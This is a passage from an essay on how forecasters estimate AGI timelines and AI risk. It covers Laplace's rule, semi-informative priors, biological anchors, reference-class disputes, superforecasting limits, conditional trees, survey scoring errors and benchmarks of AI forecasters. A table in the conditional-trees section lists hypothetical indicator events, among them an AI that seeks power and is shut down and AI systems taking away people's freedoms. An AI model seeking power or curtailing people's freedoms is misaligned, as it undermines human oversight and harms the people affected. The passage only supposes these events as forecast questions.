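A trend in computing costs is even less useful for predicting how people will use the machines. Genewein and colleagues note that any forecast of AI's effects on jobs needs further assumptions, such as which tasks will still require a human. A company that could buy a year of AI work for a few dollars might still not use it, because a regulator forbids it or nobody at the company can check the results.

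*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project's check of its own scenario, found that measured quantities such as test scores and revenue were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. The forecasters did worse on politics and public opinion. They had expected China's government to bring the country's AI companies together in a single national effort by the middle of 2026, and saw no sign that it had done so. Their largest measured error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. Researchers can estimate the drift in computing costs from six decades of data, but they have no such record of how governments and voters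 respond to machines that can do their work.

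## Starting from priors and reference classes when data are scarce

Forecasters can't extrapolate the first arrival of AGI from a trend, because it has no past values. To estimate its probability, a forecaster has to start from a *prior*, the probability she would assign before considering the specific evidence. Priors often come from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. People have proposed inventions, mathematical conjectures, economic revolutions and the evolution of the human brain as reference classes for AGI, and these lead to very different priors.

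### Laplace's rule

One can also get a number without any reference class. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what chance a person should give to the sun rising tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on every day so far. He supposed that the event has the same unknown chance on each day, and that before any evidence every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The same reasoning applies to something that keeps failing to happen. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next k trials all fail is

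(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

because nearly everything cancels. The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is therefore

k/(n + k + 1)

Most people date AI research from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt at AGI, n is 70 in 2026. The chance of AGI is then 10/81, or about 12%, within ten years and 50/121, or about 41%, within fifty. But the count could also start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and AI researchers began turning to the methods behind today's systems. That leaves 14 failures and raises the ten-year chance to 10/25, or 40%.

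| Count starts in | Failures by 2026 | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (industrial revolution) | 226 | 4% | 18% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth workshop) | 70 | 12% | 41% |
| 2000 (brain-scale computing becomes affordable) | 26 | 27% | 65% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 | 40% | 77% |

People who choose different rows can agree on every fact about AI and disagree only about when researchers began making attempts that had a real chance of working.

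The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years hardly changes the forecast from 1956 (12.5% instead of 12.3%), but counting research effort instead of time changes it a great deal. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 as it would have looked in 2020. Laplace's rule gave 20% with one trial per year since 1956, and 71% with one trial for each year of work by a single researcher.

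### Semi-informative priors

Davidson thought the rule's worst fault was its starting point. Before any evidence, it gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have given lower odds in 1956. The rule also always makes the median remaining wait about as long as the wait so far. Davidson compares this to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month.

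He therefore imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 knowing roughly how research projects tend to go. Since then, this person has heard only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI. (Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.) In place of Laplace's 50%, the person starts with a *first-trial probability* of 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next k trials is then

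k/(N + n + k − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20% as seen from 2020. Davidson preferred a value of about 300 for yearly trials, which lowers that chance to 16/379, or about 4%, and makes the median wait 299 years, counted from 1956.

With this change, the starting date hardly matters. In 2026, with N at 300, the ten-year chance is 2.6% if the count starts in 1956 and 3.1% if it starts in 2012. Seventy years of failure are weak evidence to someone who already expected to wait for centuries. Davidson concluded from this that the failures alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who argues for a lower chance because researchers have tried for so long must have believed, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

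But the answer now depends mostly on the first-trial probability, 1/N. A value of 1/100 gives 8.9% by 2036, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%. Davidson used four reference classes to choose the value.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | Most informative |
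| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | A higher figure would imply too many successes per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 open ones each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

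The conjectures provide the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI. The class Davidson found most relevant is based on a list of successes he compiled in hindsight, so it suffers from survivorship bias, which he tried to allow for. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

Davidson then changed what counts as a trial. If each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI is a trial, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because AI research was growing faster than research in general. If each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system is a trial, the estimate rises to 15%. He combined these estimates using weights he chose by intuition, including a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range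 from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial" and called the approach useless. Davidson defended the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require. He also tried a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements. The 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. This defence works for the person in isolation, who has no idea how many of the achievements researchers have already made, but everybody else has some idea and must ignore it to use the method.

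Some of the 2021 inputs are now out of date. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, according to a comment under John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

The evidence that Davidson left out also points in a different direction now. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. He calculated that if nobody built AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, so the person in isolation should have become more sceptical. Sarma and colleagues report that over the same period, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates. Davidson's figure is still a fair answer to the question he asked, but a forecaster who has seen what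 AI systems can do has little reason to rely on it alone.

### Brains and evolution as anchors

A second method starts from the only processes known to have produced general intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing speed in 1988 and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same approach, and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

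In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train *transformative AI*. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

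Each *anchor* is an estimate of the computing required, in single arithmetic operations. Davidson's report gives figures for two of them. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then it does about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds of a person's first 30 years. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together did about 10⁴¹. Other anchors lie between these and assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. For those, the computing needed for training depends on whether the network can learn from tasks that last seconds or needs tasks that last months or years. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, projected how fast effective compute would grow, and calculated when somebody could afford the required amount. The median date was about 2050.

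Each of these anchors is a reference class with only one member, so it can't give a frequency. The anchors can still give a rough scale for how much computation AGI might take, and later events can test parts of that scale. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times the estimate for a human upbringing, which is the lowest anchor. GPT-4 was not AGI, which is strong evidence against that anchor.

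Cotra (2022) revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, putting the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. The most important reason was that she had previously pictured AI that could do almost any job a remote worker can, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly develop AI with the remaining abilities. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped them up tenfold would cut the wait to one year.

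A reader of Cotra's update noticed that her probability of transformative AI rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. She replied that spending on AI could not keep growing so fast, and that each year would add less to the probability once that growth slowed.

### Which inputs were wrong

Many forecasters now expect AGI well before 2050, so several writers have looked at where Cotra's model went wrong. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) that most of it held up. Progress came largely from more computing power, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. The large error was in *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but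 it improved by about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year. Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the 22 years to about 13, so that figure accounts for most of the difference.

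Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad ability than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat. Later research instead found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

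Alexander reports that putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, a successor to Cotra's, gives AGI in 2030. But Crox, who did the calculation, found that the new growth rates alone moved full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change, about half, came from Crox's estimate that AI in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data.

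In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky attacked Open Philanthropy for relying on a median forecast 30 years away. One researcher replied that the date was too late mainly because Cotra's model left out AI's contribution to AI research. That omission can't explain much of the error up to 2025, because AI still contributed little by then, but it matters more for forecasts made now.

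Yudkowsky objected from the start that nobody could predict a date from biology, partly because researchers would discover new methods that made the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that it has, because models now improve by computing for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before it. The two sides can't settle this, because nobody said beforehand how large a change would count as a new method.

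None of these writers can yet check Cotra's median against the outcome. They have compared it with the dates that forecasters prefer today, which could also be wrong. People have measured her inputs, however, so those can be checked.

### The dispute over reference classes

People who doubt that AGI is near often point out how rare economic revolutions are. There have been two, agricultural and industrial, in roughly ten thousand years, which suggests a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. Davidson used the same two events but assumed that the chance of a revolution in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, and got an upper limit of 1 in 130.

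The count of failures depends similarly on how each year is weighted. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.2%, even with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If years are weighted in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the thousands of years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the chance is about 3%. Weighting the years this way seems better, because nobody in 5000 BC could have built a computer.

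Inventions are a more natural reference class, but the result depends on how the list is made. AGI will look likely if the list contains only technologies that scientists eventually built, and much less likely if it also includes every abandoned project. Davidson suggested a fairer test, listing what people in 1920 expected to be the great technologies of the century and checking how well his method would have predicted them.

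Evolution is the hardest reference class to judge, because it built brains by a process unlike engineering. The researcher who defended biological anchors against Yudkowsky cited a comparison of other natural things with their artificial counterparts, which found a roughly similar performance gap across cases. He conceded that this evidence was limited and fragile, and considered the method a poor way to forecast AGI but better than the alternatives.

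Some sceptics use failed predictions of human-level AI, such as those Armstrong and Sotala collected, as a reference class. But these don't provide a yearly chance of AGI, and a forecaster who has already counted 70 years without AGI should not count them as separate evidence, since most of them failed because AGI didn't arrive in those same years.

### What averaging achieves and hides

When there is no agreed reference class, many forecasters average the estimates from several. This works well when each class gives a noisy estimate of the same quantity, because independent errors partly cancel.

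A forecaster who is unsure which of several hypotheses is right can also average them, then change the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the most optimistic hypothesis would have kept only 7% of the weight, because 64 years of failure would be very surprising if it were true. Davidson found that this reweighting lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

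Whether an average is appropriate depends on how the classes are related. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* pointed out that the forecaster should take the earliest date if AI has to satisfy only one of the anchors, and the latest date if it has to satisfy all of them.

The evolution anchor shows how much this matters. More than 90% of its computing took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems probably contributed little to human intelligence. If the anchor is only an upper limit, this does little harm, because irrelevant computing makes the limit looser but not false. Karnofsky defended the report as a source of such limits in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But in a weighted average, the nematodes' computing pushes the estimated date later for no good reason. Even the limit is uncertain, because having as much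 computing power as evolution would not help engineers who didn't know which designs to search. Lin argued in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains an AGI and that engineers could search efficiently.

Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the most plausible one, near the middle, gives almost the same date on its own. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist who predicts ordinary growth next year but adds a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends the economy and a 10% chance that aliens multiply it. The extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister reading the forecast would have good reason to doubt the rest of it.

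Averaging also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. Cotra's anchors differed by 17 orders of magnitude in how much computing AGI would need, but Alexander notes that the forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified part of the reason in 2022. The model used single values for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used a range. Every anchor's date depended on that rate, so adding more anchors would not have corrected the error.

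## How forecasters handle questions that may never be scored

Somebody has to choose the inputs and weights for models such as Cotra's. *Superforecasters* seem a natural choice because they have top records in forecasting tournaments, but most tournament questions resolve within a year or two. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives several reasons why their skill may not carry over to questions about the long-range future of AI.

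Forecasters get no quick feedback on long-range questions, and they may pick up bad habits from practicing on short-range ones. For example, expecting slow change works well for the next six months but may work badly for the next twenty years.

A forecaster can gain an undeserved reputation for accuracy by always predicting no change. Suppose the world has a 2% chance of a great catastrophe every year. It then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of getting through 20 years without one. If it does, a forecaster who wrongly said 0% each year will have a better Brier score than one who correctly said 2%.

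Forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all. Most forecasters are hobbyists, and many leave as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. The public platform Metaculus used a scoring rule that rewarded forecasting on many questions, which discouraged people from spending a month on a single hard one. Because forecasters compete for scores, they have a reason to keep useful information to themselves.

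Some outcomes would make a forecaster's reward worth little or nothing. Suppose a trader gives a 50% chance that AI will make everyone very rich, and thinks a dollar would then be worth a hundredth as much to her as it is now. A contract that pays $1 in that case is worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to her. A dollar she keeps until then is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. She should therefore pay only about 1 cent for the contract, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will think she puts the chance at 1%. A contract that pays only if humans go extinct is worth nothing to her, because nobody would be left to pay her.

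A forecast of high risk may lead governments to reduce the risk. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk assuming nobody acts, but if somebody does act, that estimate can never be scored.

Sempere's biggest worry was that the truth may not be among the possibilities forecasters consider. Few people foresaw the rise of language models, and careful updating doesn't help someone who never thought of the right hypothesis. Sempere still thought forecasting did reasonably well compared with other ways of thinking about the future of AI. Forecasters have several practices for coping with these problems, some better supported by evidence than others.

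### Base rates and adjustments

Forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. For example, a founder estimating whether her start-up will succeed might look at the success rates of start-ups, new businesses in general and companies her friends have founded, then adjust for her own record and the obstacles ahead.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested how accurate a base rate is compared with AI forecasts. They had 24 AI models forecast events in simulated worlds, including games of Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They replayed each position 1,000 times with different random events to estimate the true probability of each outcome. On 750 Freeciv questions, the squared gap between forecast and true probability averaged 0.141 across the models and 0.103 for the best one. A base rate from other games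 was more accurate than any of the models, with an average of 0.074.

The models saw only a report on the game they were forecasting, up to turn 60, before most of the growth and conquest. The other games showed what usually happens afterwards. In a city-building simulation, by contrast, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate, so the details of a case can be more useful for forecasting than the average of other cases. Forecasters of AGI are in a worse position than the models in either test because they can't observe other worlds where AGI has already arrived.

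### Breaking a question into steps

A forecaster can also list the steps that must happen before an outcome, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. This is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but people easily forget to assume it.

Suppose an outcome requires eight steps, and each has an 80% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 0.8⁸, or 17%. But steps in the same technology often succeed or fail together. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that the whole problem is fairly easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all eight succeed is

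(0.95⁸ + 0.65⁸)/2 = 35%

which is twice as high. Someone who had watched seven steps succeed would have good reason to think the problem was easy, and should give the last step about 93%.

Long chains lower the estimate in other ways too. Forecasters who won't go above 95% on any step cannot give a 20-step plan more than a 36% chance, however sure they are of each step. A chain also usually describes only one route to the outcome, so it leaves out the chance of getting there another way. Listing the steps is still useful when two people disagree, because they can find the step where their estimates differ most.

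### Conditional trees

Forecasters can learn something about a distant question from events that happen much sooner. The average global temperature in 2040, for example, would give some evidence of how many people climate change will kill or displace by 2100. Choosing good indicators is harder for questions about AI, because people disagree about which events matter.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, looked for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It counted any AI-caused fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

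An interviewee first estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would greatly raise that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date such as 2030. The interviewee chose the best event, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the process for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, in which each branching point is an event that makes the final outcome more or less likely. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, and the staff sometimes made the criteria easier to meet afterward.

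The staff turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise criteria. One question is whether AI systems will take away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030. It resolves as yes if, for instance, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and then about 20 minutes on each question in a much shorter list. Eleven experts answered some of those on the short list.

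A good indicator has to be likely enough to matter and informative enough to change a forecast. The study combined these in a single number, the *value of information*. Let U be the final outcome and c the indicator event. The uncertainty in a probability x is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

which is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and highest at 50%. The value of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce this uncertainty on average:

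VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U | c)) − (1 − P(c)) × H(P(U | not c))

McCaslin and colleagues divided this by H(P(U)), the value of learning the final answer itself, so they could compare people who began with very different estimates.

One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave the loss of freedoms by 2030 a 0.5% chance. If the event happened, this person's estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. If it did not, the estimate would have to fall to (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1)/0.995, or about 0.05%, for the numbers to be consistent. The value is therefore

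0.01141 − 0.005 × 0.469 − 0.995 × 0.00623 = 0.00286

or 25% of the maximum, 0.01141. This is very high for an event with a 1 in 200 chance. It is so high because half of this person's total risk of extinction lies in worlds where the event happens. An event with a 40% chance that would only double the estimate, to 0.2%, would score about 4%.

The table gives the average score, as a percentage of the maximum, for the questions that ranked highest with either group.

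| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems deprive many people of ordinary freedoms | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
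| Experts expect extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and cheap soon | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Investment in AI is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly wanted evidence of actual harm, while the experts learned more from questions about what AI can do and whether developers can control it. The last event would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half on average but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters took it as a sign that AGI of any kind had failed to arrive.

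For comparison, the superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. This is decent evidence that interviewing experts produces better questions than choosing popular ones.

The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The person in the worked example accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6% score for the loss of freedoms, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The staff also guessed poorly which questions experts would value. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which they had picked at random from the low-ranked ones, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

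Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the chance of extinction under all 16 combinations of four events. If all four happened, their estimate would rise about elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall by about 70%. Their overall estimate had risen from 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier to 0.94%, largely because two people had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether recent events or the exercise itself had caused the increase, so breaking a question into parts may change forecasters' answers as well as help explain them.

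### Do people and models know what would change their minds?

The scores in the study also depend on forecasters' guesses about how they would react to events that have not happened. The institute can start checking those guesses when the first questions resolve in 2030. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) has already tested indicators against real changes in belief, but AI models wrote the questions, and the horizon was much shorter.

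Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. For each question, eight AI models read recent news and wrote a smaller question that should resolve within a 30-day window and shed light on the larger one. The researchers then compared the larger question's market price in the 24 hours before and after the smaller question resolved. They could see only how the price moved after the actual outcome, not how it would have moved after a different one, but averaging the size of the change over many questions still gives an unbiased estimate of the average value of information.

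*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models wrote more informative questions. But even the best model scored only a little higher than a baseline that measured price changes at random times (0.016 bits against 0.007). A small change in price does not prove that a question was useless, because prices move for unrelated reasons and traders may have guessed the answer before the smaller question resolved.

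Reber and colleagues examined whether AI models can predict which questions their own forecasts will depend on. They find these questions, which they call *cruxes*, by running the same forecast many times and looking for factual assumptions that differ between runs. In one case, a model predicted that its forecast of a Frontier Airlines bankruptcy would depend on the airline's cash, but the runs instead differed in how much weight they gave a rival's recent bankruptcy.

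Across 15 Metaculus questions and 59 college basketball games, the cruxes that models named beforehand matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. Part of the mismatch on the Metaculus questions could come from news available only in the forecasting runs. That can't explain the basketball results, where the model naming the cruxes had all the scouting reports used in the forecasts. The experts in the conditional-tree interviews also had to name cruxes beforehand and may have the same difficulty.

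### Pooling estimates

Averaging several people's forecasts usually helps, as it did in Tetlock's 25-year study, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper on the same benchmark as the 24-model study, reports a small pilot in which pooling forecasts reduced error but did not beat an uninformed guess. Ten members of the public forecast how many cities, technologies and coins civilizations would have later in two Freeciv games. Individual errors averaged 0.171, and the pooled forecast had an error of 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over every possible answer would have given an error of 0.152.

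When forecasts differ by a large factor, the combined forecast also depends on how we average them. In the conditional-tree study, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 16.8%. The ordinary average of these is 8.5%. If we instead convert them to odds, take the geometric mean and convert back, we get 2.2%. The ordinary average makes sense if each group has an even chance of being right, but we can't check that from the study.

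The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. The forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for an earlier study and Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, both had good short-range records, but Samotsvety expected AI to change the world much more.

### Scoring without an outcome

If nobody can wait for the outcome, organisers can score forecasts against other people's answers. Under *reciprocal scoring*, each forecaster predicts what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and earns more for coming closer. If the other group is careful and unbiased, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true probability. The organisers can pay everyone within weeks, even for a question about 2100.

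The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement. If the other group's median is 4%, a forecaster who said 5% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who said 20% has an error of 0.0256, even if 20% is the better estimate. A forecaster who notices a danger that everyone else has missed therefore gets a worse score for reporting it.

*Peer prediction* methods reward people for what their answers reveal about other people's answers. In one version, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an opinion and predicts how common each opinion will be. People earn points if their opinion turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel expects AGI by 2035, but the panel predicted that only 20% would. Each person in that 30% earns log₂(0.30/0.20), or about 0.58 points, for that answer. The other 70% each lose about 0.19 points, because the panel predicted that 80% would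 give their answer.

The method works because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who expect AGI soon will usually give a higher estimate of how common that view is than other people will, so they should expect an honest answer to score well. But the method encourages only honesty, so a panel whose members honestly share the same mistake can score as well as one that is right.

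The third approach is to let a later panel decide what happened. Forecasters predict the panel's verdict, so the organisers can score them even if the question is too vague for precise criteria. This requires a panel that still exists and judges fairly, so it is better suited to questions about the speed of AI progress by 2030 than to questions about human extinction. It also risks confusing what forecasters expect to happen with what they expect the panel to say.

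### What the LEAP panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in reporting on LEAP, its regular survey of AI experts. The report described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum user titotal explained that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

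Suppose an expert really does give rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to call it rapid with a probability of 90% if it is, and 20% if it is not. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

Someone who reported this as her probability of rapid progress would be overstating it by more than half.

When forecasters predict a percentage of panellists, their best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If the organisers score the squared error, as they did for this question, she should answer 36%, the average weighted by her probabilities. If they score the absolute error, she should answer 20%, because she thinks that result is the most likely. Neither answer is 23%, and a reader who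 sees only her answer cannot work out what she believes about AI.

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the respondents were answering. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress, such as household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose.

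The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended asking experts to predict the panel's choice. He said that the institute wants to measure the experts' accuracy later, and that a group's verdict is more trustworthy than that of one stubborn member. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

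titotal's proposed solution was to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask how the panel will vote. This seems better than either question alone. The direct answer shows what the expert believes, even though nobody can score it objectively, and the prediction about the panel still provides something to score.

### Conditional and causal forecasts by AI

AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and they could fill in conditional trees far larger than anyone would ask a person to complete. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected it to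 improve gradually.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a decision-maker whether one event would cause another. Suppose a forecaster says that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. The forecast may be correct only because an already weak economy makes both events more likely, not because the opposition's victory would cause a recession.

For *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause a disaster costing more than $1 billion. Claude's forecast was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Claude gave such a law only a 1.5% chance, and its explanation was that Congress would pass it so quickly only after a great shock. The same shock would make a costly disaster more likely, so the difference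 between the two forecasts doesn't show that a pause would itself raise the risk.

FutureSearch tries to avoid this by telling its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. It limits the method to cases where one person decides, supplies the background, decides soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A grant to a charity fits these conditions better than a law that hundreds of legislators must pass, which does not meet them, and FutureSearch says it has not solved its own example. Its evidence that the method works comes mainly from reading the AI's reasoning, which is weak support for a product it sells.

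Another approach is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances and compare the forecasts for combinations that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. Alexander mentions a company that does something like this but knows of no study of how well it works. Nobody can observe both what happened after a decision and what would have happened without it.

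In a game, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. In 2017 the American intelligence research agency IARPA proposed testing forecasters on rerun games of Civilization, and Lee, Merrill and Karger ran a similar test of AI models' forecasts in Freeciv. They saved a game at turn 60, changed one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, and continued playing. Telling the models about the change brought their forecasts closer to what happened, for all nine models and both changes.

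The forecasts were still poor in at least one case. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165 when the questions were worded conditionally but nothing in the game had changed. Its score rose to 0.360, worse than if it had answered 50% every time, when the government had actually become a republic. These tests were small, and the researchers played each changed game only once, so luck may have affected the scores.

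In the later study, Lee, Merrill and colleagues replayed each position 1,000 times to reduce the role of luck. They gave the 24 models one true fact about what happened after turn 60, then repeated the question. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they got the size of the change so wrong that, on average, the fact did not improve their forecasts. No model did better than a base rate calculated without the fact. A planner could therefore trust these models more on whether an event raises a risk than on how much it does.

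The models did better with simulated epidemics in which a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But for the same epidemics without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used no information the models lacked. Where scientists already have a good model of a process, it may work better than a general AI forecaster.

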